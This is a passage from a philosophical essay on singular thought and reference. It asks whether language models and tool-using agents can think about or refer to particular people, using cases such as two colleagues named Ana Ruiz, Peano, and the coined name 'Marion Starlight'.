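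Evans tested the requirement on a visitor, Sam, who sees two identical steel spheres in a gallery. If Sam later tries to wonder about just one of them, but believes nothing about it that he doesn't also believe about the other, Evans thought it clear that he fails. In another version, Sam sees one sphere, forgets the visit after a blow to the head, and returns the next day to find a different but identical sphere. Evans denied that Sam is thinking of the second sphere when he later thinks back to "that sphere", even though his memory comes from it, because Sam can do nothing that would show which sphere he means. Evans rejected what he called the photograph model, on which a thought is about whatever caused it in the right way, as a photograph is of its subject.

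Causes still matter on Evans's account. He called a thought information-based if it depends on information from perception, memory or other people's reports that the thinker treats as coming from one thing. Such a thought succeeds only if the thing that supplied the information is the thing the thinker would pick out. If they differ, the thinker has tried and failed to have a singular thought.

Openshaw objects to Evans's standard with an example. You see a waiter to your left in a restaurant, wiping a table, and wonder whether he'll be finished soon. But you are looking in a mirror, and he is on your right. It is hard to believe that you had no thought about him, yet Evans's standard implies this, because you would have walked the wrong way to find him.

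Suppose a company employs two people called Ana Ruiz, one in Lisbon and one in Porto. An agent builds a record from the Lisbon Ana's messages, but its directory search returns the Porto Ana's account. Evans's standard requires a channel of information from a thing and a procedure that leads back to the same thing, so by that standard the record is about neither Ana. It seems more natural to say that the record is about the Lisbon Ana and that the search went wrong, as with the waiter. But Evans's condition does identify the mismatch that would lead the agent to lock the wrong person out, so it works better as a check on an agent's actions than as a theory of what the agent is thinking about.

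The procedure doesn't have to work everywhere. Evans allowed that someone watching sheep on a hillside can recognise one of them even if it has a double across the valley, because the watcher would rule out the double by its location. An account number may likewise be unique only within one company's directory.

### Traces and testimony

Most philosophers who require acquaintance now accept a looser kind. Goodman and Genone mention a standard list of perception, memory and chains of communication that go back to someone who perceived the thing. Sawyer adds perceived effects, or traces. In one of Jeshion's examples, campers find a bear's footprints by a stream and later fresh droppings. One of them, knowing that bears are solitary and territorial, says, "I think we should get off his turf." Sawyer counts this as a singular thought about the bear. For this kind of contact, she requires that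 something actually left the trace and that the thinker perceives the trace.

"Newman 1" fails because a child who doesn't exist yet has left no traces. "Julius" is harder to exclude. Sawyer says that Evans introduced the name without relying on any contact, but anyone who has used a zip has perceived an effect of its inventor's work. *Singular Reference Without Singular Thought* raises this kind of worry. Looking at a McDonald's sign puts you in causal contact with whoever designed the logo, and holding your phone puts you in causal contact with the grandmother of the worker who assembled it. If all such contact counts, the requirement excludes very little. Sawyer can answer that a singular thought must also have a particular form, which most people's passing experience of a logo doesn't produce. But then the requirement of form would exclude many of the cases that acquaintance was supposed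 to exclude.

Imogen Dickie offers a way to distinguish traces that let us think about a particular person from traces that don't. Bell's *Singular Thought: Theory, Content, and Method* (2023) describes Dickie's example of the "Tremulous Hand", medievalists' name for an unidentified 13th-century writer who left about 50,000 notes in manuscripts, recognisable by their shaky, left-leaning handwriting. A scholar who studies the notes carefully can form beliefs that would be false of their writer only through bad luck. For Dickie, this is what makes them beliefs about that person. Seeing a logo gives you no comparable way to form true beliefs about its designer.

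An agent can easily have this kind of contact. A message from Ana, a manager's message about her, or an edit she made to a shared document would be enough, as long as it reached the agent's context window. Dickie's test also requires the agent to update its record in ways that tend to be accurate about Ana.

### Files that store information from one source

Many philosophers now describe singular thought in terms of mental files, stores of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. *Mental Files* (Goodman 2024) traces the idea partly to P. F. Strawson, who compared the mind to a machine with one card for each cluster of identifying knowledge. Someone who doesn't realise that two clusters concern the same individual therefore has two cards for that individual.

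Files explain how beliefs about one thing combine. In an example from Kent Bach, you believe that Dick Holloway was in your class at school and that he thought the largest number was "infinity twelve". To infer that someone in your class thought this, you have to take both beliefs to be about the same boy. Adding a belief that they are about the same boy wouldn't be enough, because you would also have to take that belief to be about him, and so on without end. At some point, the way you store the beliefs has to link them. An agent's memory store can link "designer" and "Lisbon" by putting them in one record.

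A file can also last while its contents change. John Perry imagined keeping a card on each student in a class. After the first lecture, he erases "the student in the seat first to my left" and changes "has on a red sweater" to "once wore a red sweater". The card still concerns the same student, because he develops each version from the last to keep track of her. An agent's record persists in this sense if its updates follow one individual. The entry labelled "Hartley lead" also persists, but it follows whoever owns the Hartley contract, and each new owner replaces the last. So a persisting record isn't enough to show singular thought.

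Recanati adds the condition that a file exists to exploit a relation through which the thinker can gain information about a thing, such as seeing it or hearing about it. The file refers to the thing the thinker has that relation to, even if much of the information in the file is false. Some files last only as long as the relation does, such as the one you use for a mountain while looking at it. Others collect information from any source and outlast any particular contact with the thing.

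This seems to rule out singular thoughts without acquaintance, but Recanati treats the relation as something a file needs for its justification. Someone can open a file before the relation exists, because they expect to need it. He distinguishes three stages:

- Someone introduces a name for whatever fits a description.
- They open a file, expecting information about the thing to arrive.
- The information arrives.

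Theorists who accept his framework can say that singular thought begins at any of these stages. According to Bell, Recanati himself separates the vehicle of a singular thought from its content. An expectation of contact is enough for the vehicle, but the thought has singular content only if the expectation is correct. Leverrier's file on Neptune met both conditions, since astronomers later observed the planet. His later file on "Vulcan", a planet that turned out not to exist, was a vehicle without singular content. Evans did not expect contact with Julius, so his stipulation produced neither the vehicle nor the content.

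An agent can meet the requirement for singular thought by having a channel that keeps bringing in information about a person, such as a rule that sends new mail from Ana to her record. It can also open a record for "whoever keeps renaming this folder" and set an alert for the next change. If the alert leads to someone, the record was about that person from the start.

### Files for things that matter

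Jeshion's theory, which she calls cognitivism, does not require a channel. It holds that a singular thought is one we have through a mental file, and that the mind opens a file on an individual only if that individual matters to the thinker's plans, projects, feelings or motivations. Suppose you pass a car with a parking ticket, say "She'll be upset" and think no more about it. Jeshion counts this as a descriptive thought about the car's owner. But suppose a frightened student looks at some parcels shortly after a mail bombing, when nobody knows who the Unabomber is, and thinks that the Unabomber may have sent one. Jeshion counts this thought as singular. Julius and Newman 1 made no difference to anyone's plans, so she says that Evans and Kaplan had no singular thoughts about them.

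Her main argument is based on the role thoughts play in the mind. One person sees a car coming straight at her and jumps aside. Another has the same experience with no car there, and also jumps. Their thoughts play the same role, so a theory that groups thoughts by what they do should group these two together, even though only one person sees a real car.

Sawyer objects that mattering comes in degrees, but opening a file presumably does not. Sawyer admits that acquaintance comes in degrees too. If the threshold for mattering is low, the owner of the ticketed car may briefly matter enough to pass it. Sawyer also argues that Jeshion's treatment of "Julius" conflicts with one of Jeshion's own arguments. Jeshion argues elsewhere that a name introduced by a description doesn't have the description as its meaning, because people can use the name competently without knowing the description. If so,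 thoughts about Julius aren't descriptive either, and cognitivism risks becoming semantic instrumentalism.

Jeshion's best examples don't require her theory. The Unabomber left bombs and the bear left droppings, so traces explain both cases. In Sawyer's terms, both people who jump out of the way have thoughts of singular form, but only the one facing a real car has a successful singular thought.

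Sawyer's remaining objection, which matters most for agents, is that cognitivism doesn't yet explain what makes a file about one individual rather than another. An agent with an urgent task concerning "Ana Ruiz" has good reason to open a record, but the urgency doesn't determine which of the two Anas the record is about. Something else must determine that, and the obvious candidate is a causal link to one of them.

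Someone can also care about having a thing of a certain kind without caring about any particular one. In another of Jeshion's examples, a man plans a cake-delivery business, names it "Dessert Sensations" and hopes it will succeed. Sawyer points out that starting such a business matters to him, but it doesn't follow that one particular future business does. For an agent to pass Jeshion's test, a particular individual has to play a role in its goals. If a charity's agent has the task of sending a gift to the first baby of the 22nd century, its goal may be only that some baby receives it.

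### Liberalism and the evidence of belief reports

John Hawthorne and David Manley deny that singular thought requires acquaintance at all, a view they call liberalism. The main argument for it comes from belief reports. Openshaw presents it as a conflict between three claims:

- If a report such as "Alice believes that Benjamin is kind" is true, then Alice believes something whose content is about Benjamin in particular.
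- Believing such a content is enough for a singular thought about him.
- A singular thought about him requires acquaintance with him.

Openshaw illustrates the conflict with a story about the Queen, who wants to honour a spy and asks an assistant to choose the best performer on one of six continents. The assistant rolls a die to pick the continent, gets Asia, and finds in the secret files that the best performer there is Bond. The Queen hears only that someone has won. At the ceremony, in the Queen's absence, the assistant says, "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero." This report seems true, but the Queen has had no contact with Bond. Liberals respond by giving up the acquaintance requirement.

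Recanati thinks this relies too heavily on reports. John has never heard of Ann, who is six, but he believes that every six-year-old can learn to play tennis in ten lessons. Someone who knows this can tell Ann, "John believes that you can learn to play tennis in ten lessons," and in a sense this is true. If that is enough for John to have a singular thought about Ann, little difference remains between singular and general thought.

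Openshaw defends acquaintance by arguing that "believes" expresses different relations in different contexts. Suppose an ancient Babylonian sees Venus in the evening sky and thinks it is bright. "He believes that Hesperus is bright" is true. "He believes that Phosphorus is bright" usually sounds false, even though both names refer to Venus. But it can be true when nobody cares how he thinks of the planet. On Openshaw's account, the context determines how closely the words of a report have to match the believer's way of representing the thing. At the ceremony the standard is low, so the report about the Queen is true. It doesn't follow that she has a singular thought, because the requirements for singular thought are the same in every context. So believing a content about Bond, in this undemanding sense, isn't always enough for a singular thought about him.

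This is a good answer to the argument from reports, and cases unrelated to acquaintance support it. But it doesn't show that singular thought requires acquaintance, and Openshaw deliberately leaves open what acquaintance would have to be. He also distinguishes strong liberals, who say that anyone who can have a descriptive thought about a thing can have a singular one, from weak liberals, who require something more. For strong liberals, an agent could have a singular thought about the owner of the Hartley contract if it could think of "the owner of the Hartley contract", whoever that is. Weak liberals might also require a name-like label that the agent uses for the owner. On either view, a true sentence in a log about what the agent believes may reflect the engineer's interests more than the agent's thinking.

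### If the agent has no mind

Something without a mind strictly fails all of these standards, because they are standards for thoughts, but parts of them still apply to its records. Without its references to knowledge, Evans's requirement becomes a test of whether the source of a record is also the thing that the agent's search would select. What remains of traces and testimony is a causal history. A photograph also has a causal history, so such a history can show whom a record came from without showing that anyone is thinking about that person.

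The idea of a mental file carries over to software most easily, since Strawson and Perry originally described files as cards. Recanati's expectation becomes a way for new information to reach a record. The feelings in Jeshion's condition, such as fear, don't carry over, but an individual can still have a place in a task list that controls what the software does next. Nothing in Russell's standard carries over, because it consists entirely of awareness. Under liberalism, the only question is whether the agent's words refer.

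Moldovan (2015), in *Singular Thought: The Division of Explanatory Labor*, argues that no single account can cover everything that philosophers call singular thought. He separates a thought's fitness to refer, which files can explain, from its success in referring, which acquaintance can help to explain. An evaluator can therefore test separately whether an agent's record works as a file on one individual and whether contact has linked it to the right individual, and an agent can pass one test and fail the other.

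The table compares three systems that deal with Ana Ruiz, on the assumption that all three can have thoughts. A user tells the bare model that a colleague called Ana Ruiz is leaving and asks for a farewell note. The model with a memory store has a record it built from her messages in the spring but can't reach the mail system or the directory. The agent with tools receives her new messages, updates her record and can look up her account.

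| Standard | Bare model | Model with a memory store | Agent in contact through tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russell's direct awareness | No | No | No |
| Evans's discriminating knowledge | No, it can't single her out | Only if the record sets her apart from everyone else | Yes, if the lookup leads to the Ana who wrote the messages |
| Perception and memory only | No | No | Not for Ana, but arguably for a file it opens |
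| Traces and testimony | Yes, through the user's message | Yes, through her earlier messages | Yes |
| Recanati's files | At most a temporary file | Yes, if the record keeps track of her | Yes, and the channel is live |
| Jeshion's cognitivism | Only if she matters to its task | Only if she has a role in its goals | Yes, once it has a task that concerns her |
| Liberalism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

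## Tracing a name the model learned in training

A language model can write about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano because its training text contains sentences about him. On Kripke's causal picture, the name "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano if the right kind of causal chain connects the output to him. The people who wrote the training text belong to such a chain. Philosophers disagree about whether training extends the chain to the model. Much of the disagreement is about whether the model would need intentions of its own.

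### The argument from the history of the text

A model that has learned only from text has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. It has received only strings of symbols, and the shape of a string doesn't determine what the string refers to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related point with an imaginary octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. As Koch retells the story, the octopus could learn to imitate their use of the word "coconut" perfectly and still be unable to connect the word to the world.

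Mandelkern and Linzen think this worry rests on a mistaken idea of what reference requires. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The strings in the training text have a history. People used "Peano" to refer to Peano, and their uses trace back to him.
2. A speaker can refer to someone by name while knowing almost nothing about that person and being wrong about the rest.
3. Such a speaker succeeds by belonging to a speech community whose use of the name traces back to its bearer.
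4. So a model's lack of experience, true beliefs and ability to recognise things doesn't prevent its words from referring.
5. If the model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.
6. Models converse in largely ordinary ways, which is some evidence that they belong.
7. So the words that models produce may well refer.

Step 2 comes from Kripke's arguments about ignorance and error. It applies to the logic student Luke even if all he has read about Peano is the false claim that Peano proved what Gödel in fact proved. Luke's reference to Peano also doesn't depend on knowing what Peano's contemporaries called him. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a case in which both men's contemporaries called them "Georg Kreisel" and their present names came later, and Luke would still refer to Peano.

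Words for kinds of things work similarly. In Hilary Putnam's example, many people can't tell elms from beeches. If one of these people points at an elm and says, "This is a beech," the sentence is false, so "beech" refers to beeches even when this person uses it. Part of the reason is that ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that models belong to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen made membership the central question in an earlier version of the paper. In the published version, they ask whether the model's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano through the right kind of causal chain, and they treat ordinary conversation as evidence that it does. This is an improvement for an evaluator, who can examine a chain one name at a time. They also consider whether membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from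 "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". This requirement is no great obstacle, because models are better placed to learn connections between words than anything else.

Mandelkern and Linzen use the example of Izzy to argue that isolation from the world is no obstacle either. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with anyone is through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably accept that he refers to Peano. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and our confidence that he refers to Peano may depend on his having a mind, while people dispute whether models have minds.

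### Objections from Ostertag and from internalism

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag attacks naive externalism, his name for the view that a word's history is enough to ground its reference. He argues that a good explanation has to cite a relevant difference. For example, to explain why John developed paresis (a complication of untreated syphilis) when José and Maryan did not, we have to cite something that John had and they lacked. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different liquid, XYZ, looks like water and fills the rivers. History explains why our word "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because XYZ played no part in the history of our word. But the word also traces back to oxygen, which every sample of water contains, so its history can't explain why it doesn't refer to oxygen.

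Deferring to chemists doesn't solve this. Chemists use "water" for different things in different experiments, and a chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath doesn't mean pure H₂O. Speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do that without beliefs or intentions.

Names raise the same difficulty. The history of the name "Peano" leads back to Peano's parents as well as to Peano himself, so something must make it his name and not theirs. On Kripke's account, people's intentions do this, and Ostertag points out that intentions also connect later uses of the name to earlier ones.

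The oxygen problem weakens the case for models less than it might seem, because a model doesn't have to establish what "water" or "Peano" refers to. Human speakers somehow settled that before anyone assembled the training text, and the model only has to inherit the reference. But this reply doesn't answer Ostertag's point about the later links, because inheriting a name's reference requires the intentions Kripke describes. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model could have such intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

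Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require some intention. A plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the name as one's community does, the kind a young child can have. The required intention can't be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. They leave open whether models can have the implicit intention.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism itself. As internalists, they hold that a word's meaning depends on the speaker's mind, not on a link between the word and the world. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and we treat them differently because we suspect that Luke meant something. Baggio and Murphy follow P. F. Strawson in holding that only people refer, not words, so for them neither a model nor its words can refer.

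They also argue that the causal picture fits only a narrow class of words. It is unclear what "democracy" would trace back to, or what place "here" refers to when a model writes it. Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion should therefore cover only names and terms for natural kinds such as water. This restriction matters little to an evaluator, because an agent's records mostly contain names of particular people and things.

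In another of their examples, a model learns only from photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and becomes as fluent as a model that learned from Wikipedia. Baggio and Murphy think this would obviously have no philosophical significance. But an externalist can agree that the ant-trail model's words don't refer, since nobody ever used its training text to refer to anything, and would say that this is why history matters.

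Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to call a false sentence in a machine-written biography of Peano false. They suggest replacing reference with aboutness, so that a model's text is about whatever it would have been about if a person had written it. This works well for "Peano" but less well for a name that several people share, because the answer depends on which writer we imagine. A sentence containing "Ana Ruiz" would be about one woman if her manager had written it and about another if a fan of the novelist Ana Ruiz had. To choose between these writers, an evaluator would have to look at where the model got the name, which is the externalist's method.

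### The argument that models lack the necessary intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that people can refer despite ignorance. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models have none of them.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. This suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though another interpretation was more natural. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from such cases, arguing that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so the speaker's attitudes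 have to determine which conventions apply.

The intention doesn't have to be conscious. It is enough that the speaker's concept of a thing explains why she uses a certain word. Suppose Lucy learns the name "Peano" from a web page and later gives it to her pet aardvark. She then has two concepts, and what she refers to depends on which of them leads her to say "Peano". Models lack even this, in their view, for several reasons:

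- The software that divides text into tokens goes by how often characters occur together, so many tokens are not meaningful words or parts of words.
- "Bat" has the same vector (the list of numbers that encodes it) whether the text concerns animals or sport.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for words.
- Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens.

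The point about tokens would also imply that printed names don't refer. A printer who sets a page in movable type works with pieces that mean nothing on their own, and the names on the page still refer.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network. The network then adjusts each word's vector based on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and perhaps also for two people with the same name. These states don't prove that the model has intentions, but they might play part of the role that Lucy's two concepts play, and experiments can test whether they do in a given model.

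The remaining reasons aren't decisive either. A network that could have processed protein data may still have learned about people from text about people. Training rewards prediction, but that doesn't determine which internal states a model uses to predict.

To explain why the outputs seem meaningful, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend, often without noticing, that a competent speaker produced the text. They call the result ersatz meaning. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, we take "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer useful. On this view, an office agent's note that "Ana Ruiz has left" would be neither true nor false, and whom it concerned would depend on how a reader interpreted it. This is a serious problem when the agent may revoke someone's access on the basis of a note that no person has read.

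### Ways of meeting the intention requirement

To show that a model's names can refer even if it has no mental states, Koch separates learning a name from using it later. Once people have learned the name "Obama", they mostly use it automatically, and they still refer to Obama as long as they don't decide to use it for something else. A model meets this condition trivially, because it can't decide anything.

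Learning the name also requires something to ensure that the learner's uses will continue the earlier ones. In people this is an intention, and Koch argues that a model's design can do the same, because engineers build models to use words as they are used in the training text. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases such as the person who names an aardvark "Napoleon". Such cases don't arise if a system can't depart from other people's usage on purpose.

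Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that Koch overlooks implicit intentions, which guide most of what people do when they walk, eat or talk. If someone mentioned Obama several times and then told you that she had no intention of referring to anyone, you would begin to doubt that she had been talking about him, yet she satisfies Koch's condition for later uses. Green also doubts that models use words in just the same way as the people who wrote the training text. Those people may have been describing a red beach ball in front of them, or apologising. A text-only model can't see the ball, and it learns words from statistics about where they occur.

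Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that design and intention can serve the same function by different means. Models don't have to learn words as people do. They also don't have to do everything people do with words, since a person who couldn't apologise could still refer to people by name.

This reply is partly convincing, but design is less specific than intention. Kripke's speaker intends to use a particular name as a particular person used it, whereas a model's design only makes its output resemble the training text in general. If a name is common in the text and has one well-known bearer, the difference hardly matters. If the name occurs only a few times, the model may combine phrases from stories about several people, and its design doesn't guarantee that the output continues the use of the name for any one of them. Koch's argument therefore supports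 presuming that a name in a model's output refers, unless evidence about that name shows otherwise.

Green prefers a different argument for the same conclusion, based on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words with some sensitivity to their grammar, whether or not one understands them. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing only which word is the noun and which is the verb, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. If dust settled in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that the names they produce have their usual reference.

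Koch answers that a phatic act also requires an intention to produce words of a certain language. A competent speaker who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" hasn't said "go". Koch also objects that grammar can't connect a name to its bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and someone he has never heard of happens to have it, he hasn't referred to that person. Green could reply that the string must already be a name in the speaker's language. But then what makes the model's string an instance of that name and not a lookalike? The obvious answer is the string's history.

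Others find the intention elsewhere or do without it. Pepp argues that borrowing a name's reference requires no intention. Wheeler appeals to the intentions of a model's designers. A designer may never have heard of Peano, so these intentions can only be general, and they seem to add little to what Koch already gets from the design. Borg relies on deference. If deferring must itself be intentional, the original problem remains, so deference helps only if a system can defer simply by being disposed to follow other people's usage.

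Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that standard versions of externalism build in features that only human speakers have, and that a theory for AI should leave these out. On their version of Evans's account, a name used by an AI system can denote the dominant causal source of the information tied to that name in training. Koch suggests that, in a language model, this information could be data about which words tend to occur near the name. People produced those patterns by writing about someone, so the name would refer to whoever was the main source of what they believed.

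Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. The model's vector for the name may have no dominant source, or its dominant source may be a famous boxer, in which case the model would refer to the boxer even while telling another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to a theory that assigns one bearer to each name in a model. Cappelen and Dever's idea looks better when applied to each use of the name separately. In the credit case, the main source of what the model writes is presumably the customer's record in its context window.

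Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière focus on the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. As Lederman and Mahowald describe their view, a word refers only if some standard of correctness ties its use to the world. Human trainers supply this standard when they rate a model's answers, because they are judging whether the answers are true. This would explain why a wrong answer about Peano counts as a mistake and not just as unusual text. But raters can also reward an answer for being pleasant. The view also implies that "Peano" begins to refer to him partway through training, after the model has already learned the name and everything it associates with it.

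### Reference passed on by copying

Lederman and Mahowald show in more detail how a system without beliefs, desires or intentions could produce words that refer. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", that written instance of the name has basic reference. The same name in a printed copy of the biography has derivative reference, because it refers to the poet through its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. By definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. Derivative reference doesn't require anyone to supervise the copying. If a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier that copied it by accident, the name on the copy would still refer to Shakespeare.

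Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider a series of systems, starting with very simple ones.

| System | How it produces text | Do copied names refer? | Do whole sentences have meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photocopier | Copies a page | Yes | Yes, but none are new |
| Unigram model | Copies single words at random | Yes | No |
| n-gram model with a very large n | Chooses each word by the long run of words before it | Yes | Yes, but it mostly repeats its source |
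| Language model | Predicts each token from its context | Yes | Yes, including new ones |

A unigram model ignores word order. The probability that its next five words will be "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is

P(Shakespeare) × P(was) × P(born) × P(in) × P(1564),

where each factor is that word's share of the source text. The product is minute, and almost everything the model writes is gibberish. Each copy of "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, since it comes from an inscription that does. But if the whole string did appear, Lederman and Mahowald would call it a fluke. Nothing in its history binds the words together into a sentence.

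An n-gram model chooses each word according to what followed the previous n − 1 words in the source:

P(next word | previous n − 1 words).

If n is 1,000, the preceding 999 words will almost always have occurred only once in the training text, so the model can only continue as the source did. Its sentences have meaning because they are copied from meaningful sentences, as a photocopy's are.

To explain how a new sentence can inherit its meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, but it has a meaning, even if nobody has written it before. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, but they form a meaningful sentence because the program preserves grammatical structure. Roughly, its output would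 be grammatical if its input were, and ungrammatical otherwise. Lederman and Mahowald call this causal sensitivity.

They propose that the relevant feature for language models is intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text by following the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but it would produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

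Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, training would give the model the same weights and outputs. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whether the page was in English or English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies normally have meaning. So a system can pass on meaning without being able to detect it. They are more convincing when they say that a copying process has to preserve the meaning of its source, which careless copying by hand might not do. A language model alters its sources far more than a photocopier does, so it is harder to be sure that it has preserved any particular meaning.

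The main difficulty with names is that a name in a model's output may have thousands of originals, whereas a photocopied name has one. Some uses of "Aristotle" in the training text refer to the philosopher and others to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Green accepts that the name in the model's output is then ambiguous. The context often shows which man is the likely bearer, for example if the sentence mentions the doctrine of the four causes or Jackie Onassis. Where it doesn't, there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. This seems right, and it applies equally to derivative reference.

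Finding a name in the training text is not enough to identify whom it refers to in a given output. Suppose the text included reviews of the novelist Ana Ruiz, and a manager asks the office agent for a farewell note to a colleague in Lisbon who is also named Ana Ruiz. The agent writes a note wishing her luck with her next novel. The name came from the manager's message, and the remark about the novel probably came from the reviews. The note is still about the colleague, but it falsely implies that she writes novels. An evaluator who looked only at the training text would wrongly conclude that the note was about the novelist.

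### Consumers of a name

In his later work, Gareth Evans distinguished producers from consumers in the practice of using a name. Producers know the bearer and can recognise them as the person with that name. They keep the name attached to that person and supply new information about the bearer. Consumers learn the name from others and depend on what the producers have found out. Peano's family and colleagues were producers in the practice of calling him "Peano", and almost everyone who uses his name today is a consumer.

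Some philosophers apply this distinction to language models. A model that learned the name from text can be a consumer, because the text goes back to people who knew Peano, but it can't be a producer, because it has had no dealings with him that would let it add information. Most human users of the name are in the same position. Because a model is only a consumer, its mistakes don't change whom the name refers to. If it writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, it spreads a falsehood about Peano but doesn't turn "Peano" into a name for Gödel.

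Evans had human speakers in mind, so his distinction doesn't settle whether a consumer has to intend to join the practice, but it does show how little a consumer has to contribute. If design or copying can keep a name's use continuous with that of the producers, as argued by Koch and by Lederman and Mahowald, it is hard to see how intending to join the practice would help determine what the name refers to.

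### What a traced chain establishes

If one of these accounts is correct, an evaluator who traces "Peano" in a model's output to text about Peano has shown that the word refers to him. What the model wrote is then true or false of Peano, however readers interpret it. Evaluators can rarely inspect the training text, so they usually rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the name belongs to one well-documented person and whether the rest of the output fits that person.

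A traced chain doesn't show that the agent has a singular thought about Peano. The accidental photocopy of "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, but the photocopier has no thoughts about him. Koch's argument likewise assumes that the model has no mental states. An account that makes it easier for a model's words to refer also makes their reference weaker evidence that the model thinks.

If reference required an implicit intention and a model turned out to have one, there would be some reason to credit the model with thoughts. Philosophers would still disagree about whether any of those thoughts were about Peano in particular. Luke refers to Peano by name, but by Evans's standard he can't think about him, because he knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel. By standards that accept testimony, the sentence Luke read gives him enough contact with Peano to think about him, and a model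 with thoughts could qualify in the same way.

Koch leaves open whether the model itself refers to anyone, as a speaker does, but has some sympathy for the view that a model always refers to whatever its words refer to. On that view, a model could never be like the person who saw Marta across the office and called her "Ana". But an agent can write "Ana Ruiz" in its log while passing Marta's account number to the tool that revokes access. An evaluator who traced the name's history would then identify Ana, although the agent had revoked Marta's access.

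## Judging names the agent coins and things it first meets while acting

A causal chain can explain how "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, because people used the name for him before the model did. This explanation doesn't work for names that an agent coins in ordinary work, such as "Wobbly" for an unreliable server in its notes, because nobody used them before the agent did. Agents also come across files, users and objects that did not exist when training ended. In both cases an evaluator has to look beyond the training text to find what determines which thing a name refers to.

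### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald call the difficulty about coined names the novel reference problem. They present two cases but ran only the first, in which they asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If the model did the task as asked, nobody in its training text had used that name for him, so the name can't have derivative reference, the kind that a photocopied name inherits from its original.

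In the second case, which they only propose, a model draws a new picture from keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. They consider this the more powerful example because the chimney of a house the model has just drawn did not exist before, whereas Robespierre already had a name that the model knew.

The case they ran also leaves it unclear whether the model had picked a particular person, a doubt they don't raise. Saint-Just sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day, so most of these facts fit him too. The model's output never showed whom it had picked, if anyone. The model writes one token at a time, so it could have started with a vague revolutionary and made him more specific as it went. "Marion Starlight" would then have begun as something like the name of a fictional character. The picture avoids this problem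 because the part that needs a name is already in the context window.

Many names that agents coin are easier to judge than either case. If a coding agent creates a folder called "staging-2", the file system links that name to that folder, regardless of what, if anything, the agent intends. If "Wobbly" occurs only in the agent's notes, no comparable system links it to anything.

### Borrowing the intention from people

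On Kripke's account, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. If the model has no intentions, perhaps people supply them. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups who might do so and reject or doubt each one.

The first group is the people who rate a model's answers during training. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that these ratings supply the standard of correctness that reference needs. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture in reply that a model without this training could probably do the naming task well enough to give us equally good reason to think its names refer.

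The intentions of the model's creators might also give coined names their reference. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the display still refers to that temperature because its makers intended every reading to work that way. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the coined names referred only in the second team's copy. Wheeler defends the appeal to designers' intentions in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, arguing that a model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value even if its names don't belong to human chains of communication. Another possible problem for this view is that the thermometer's makers connected each reading to a temperature by a fixed rule, whereas no designer laid down a rule that connects "Marion Starlight" to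 Robespierre and not to Saint-Just.

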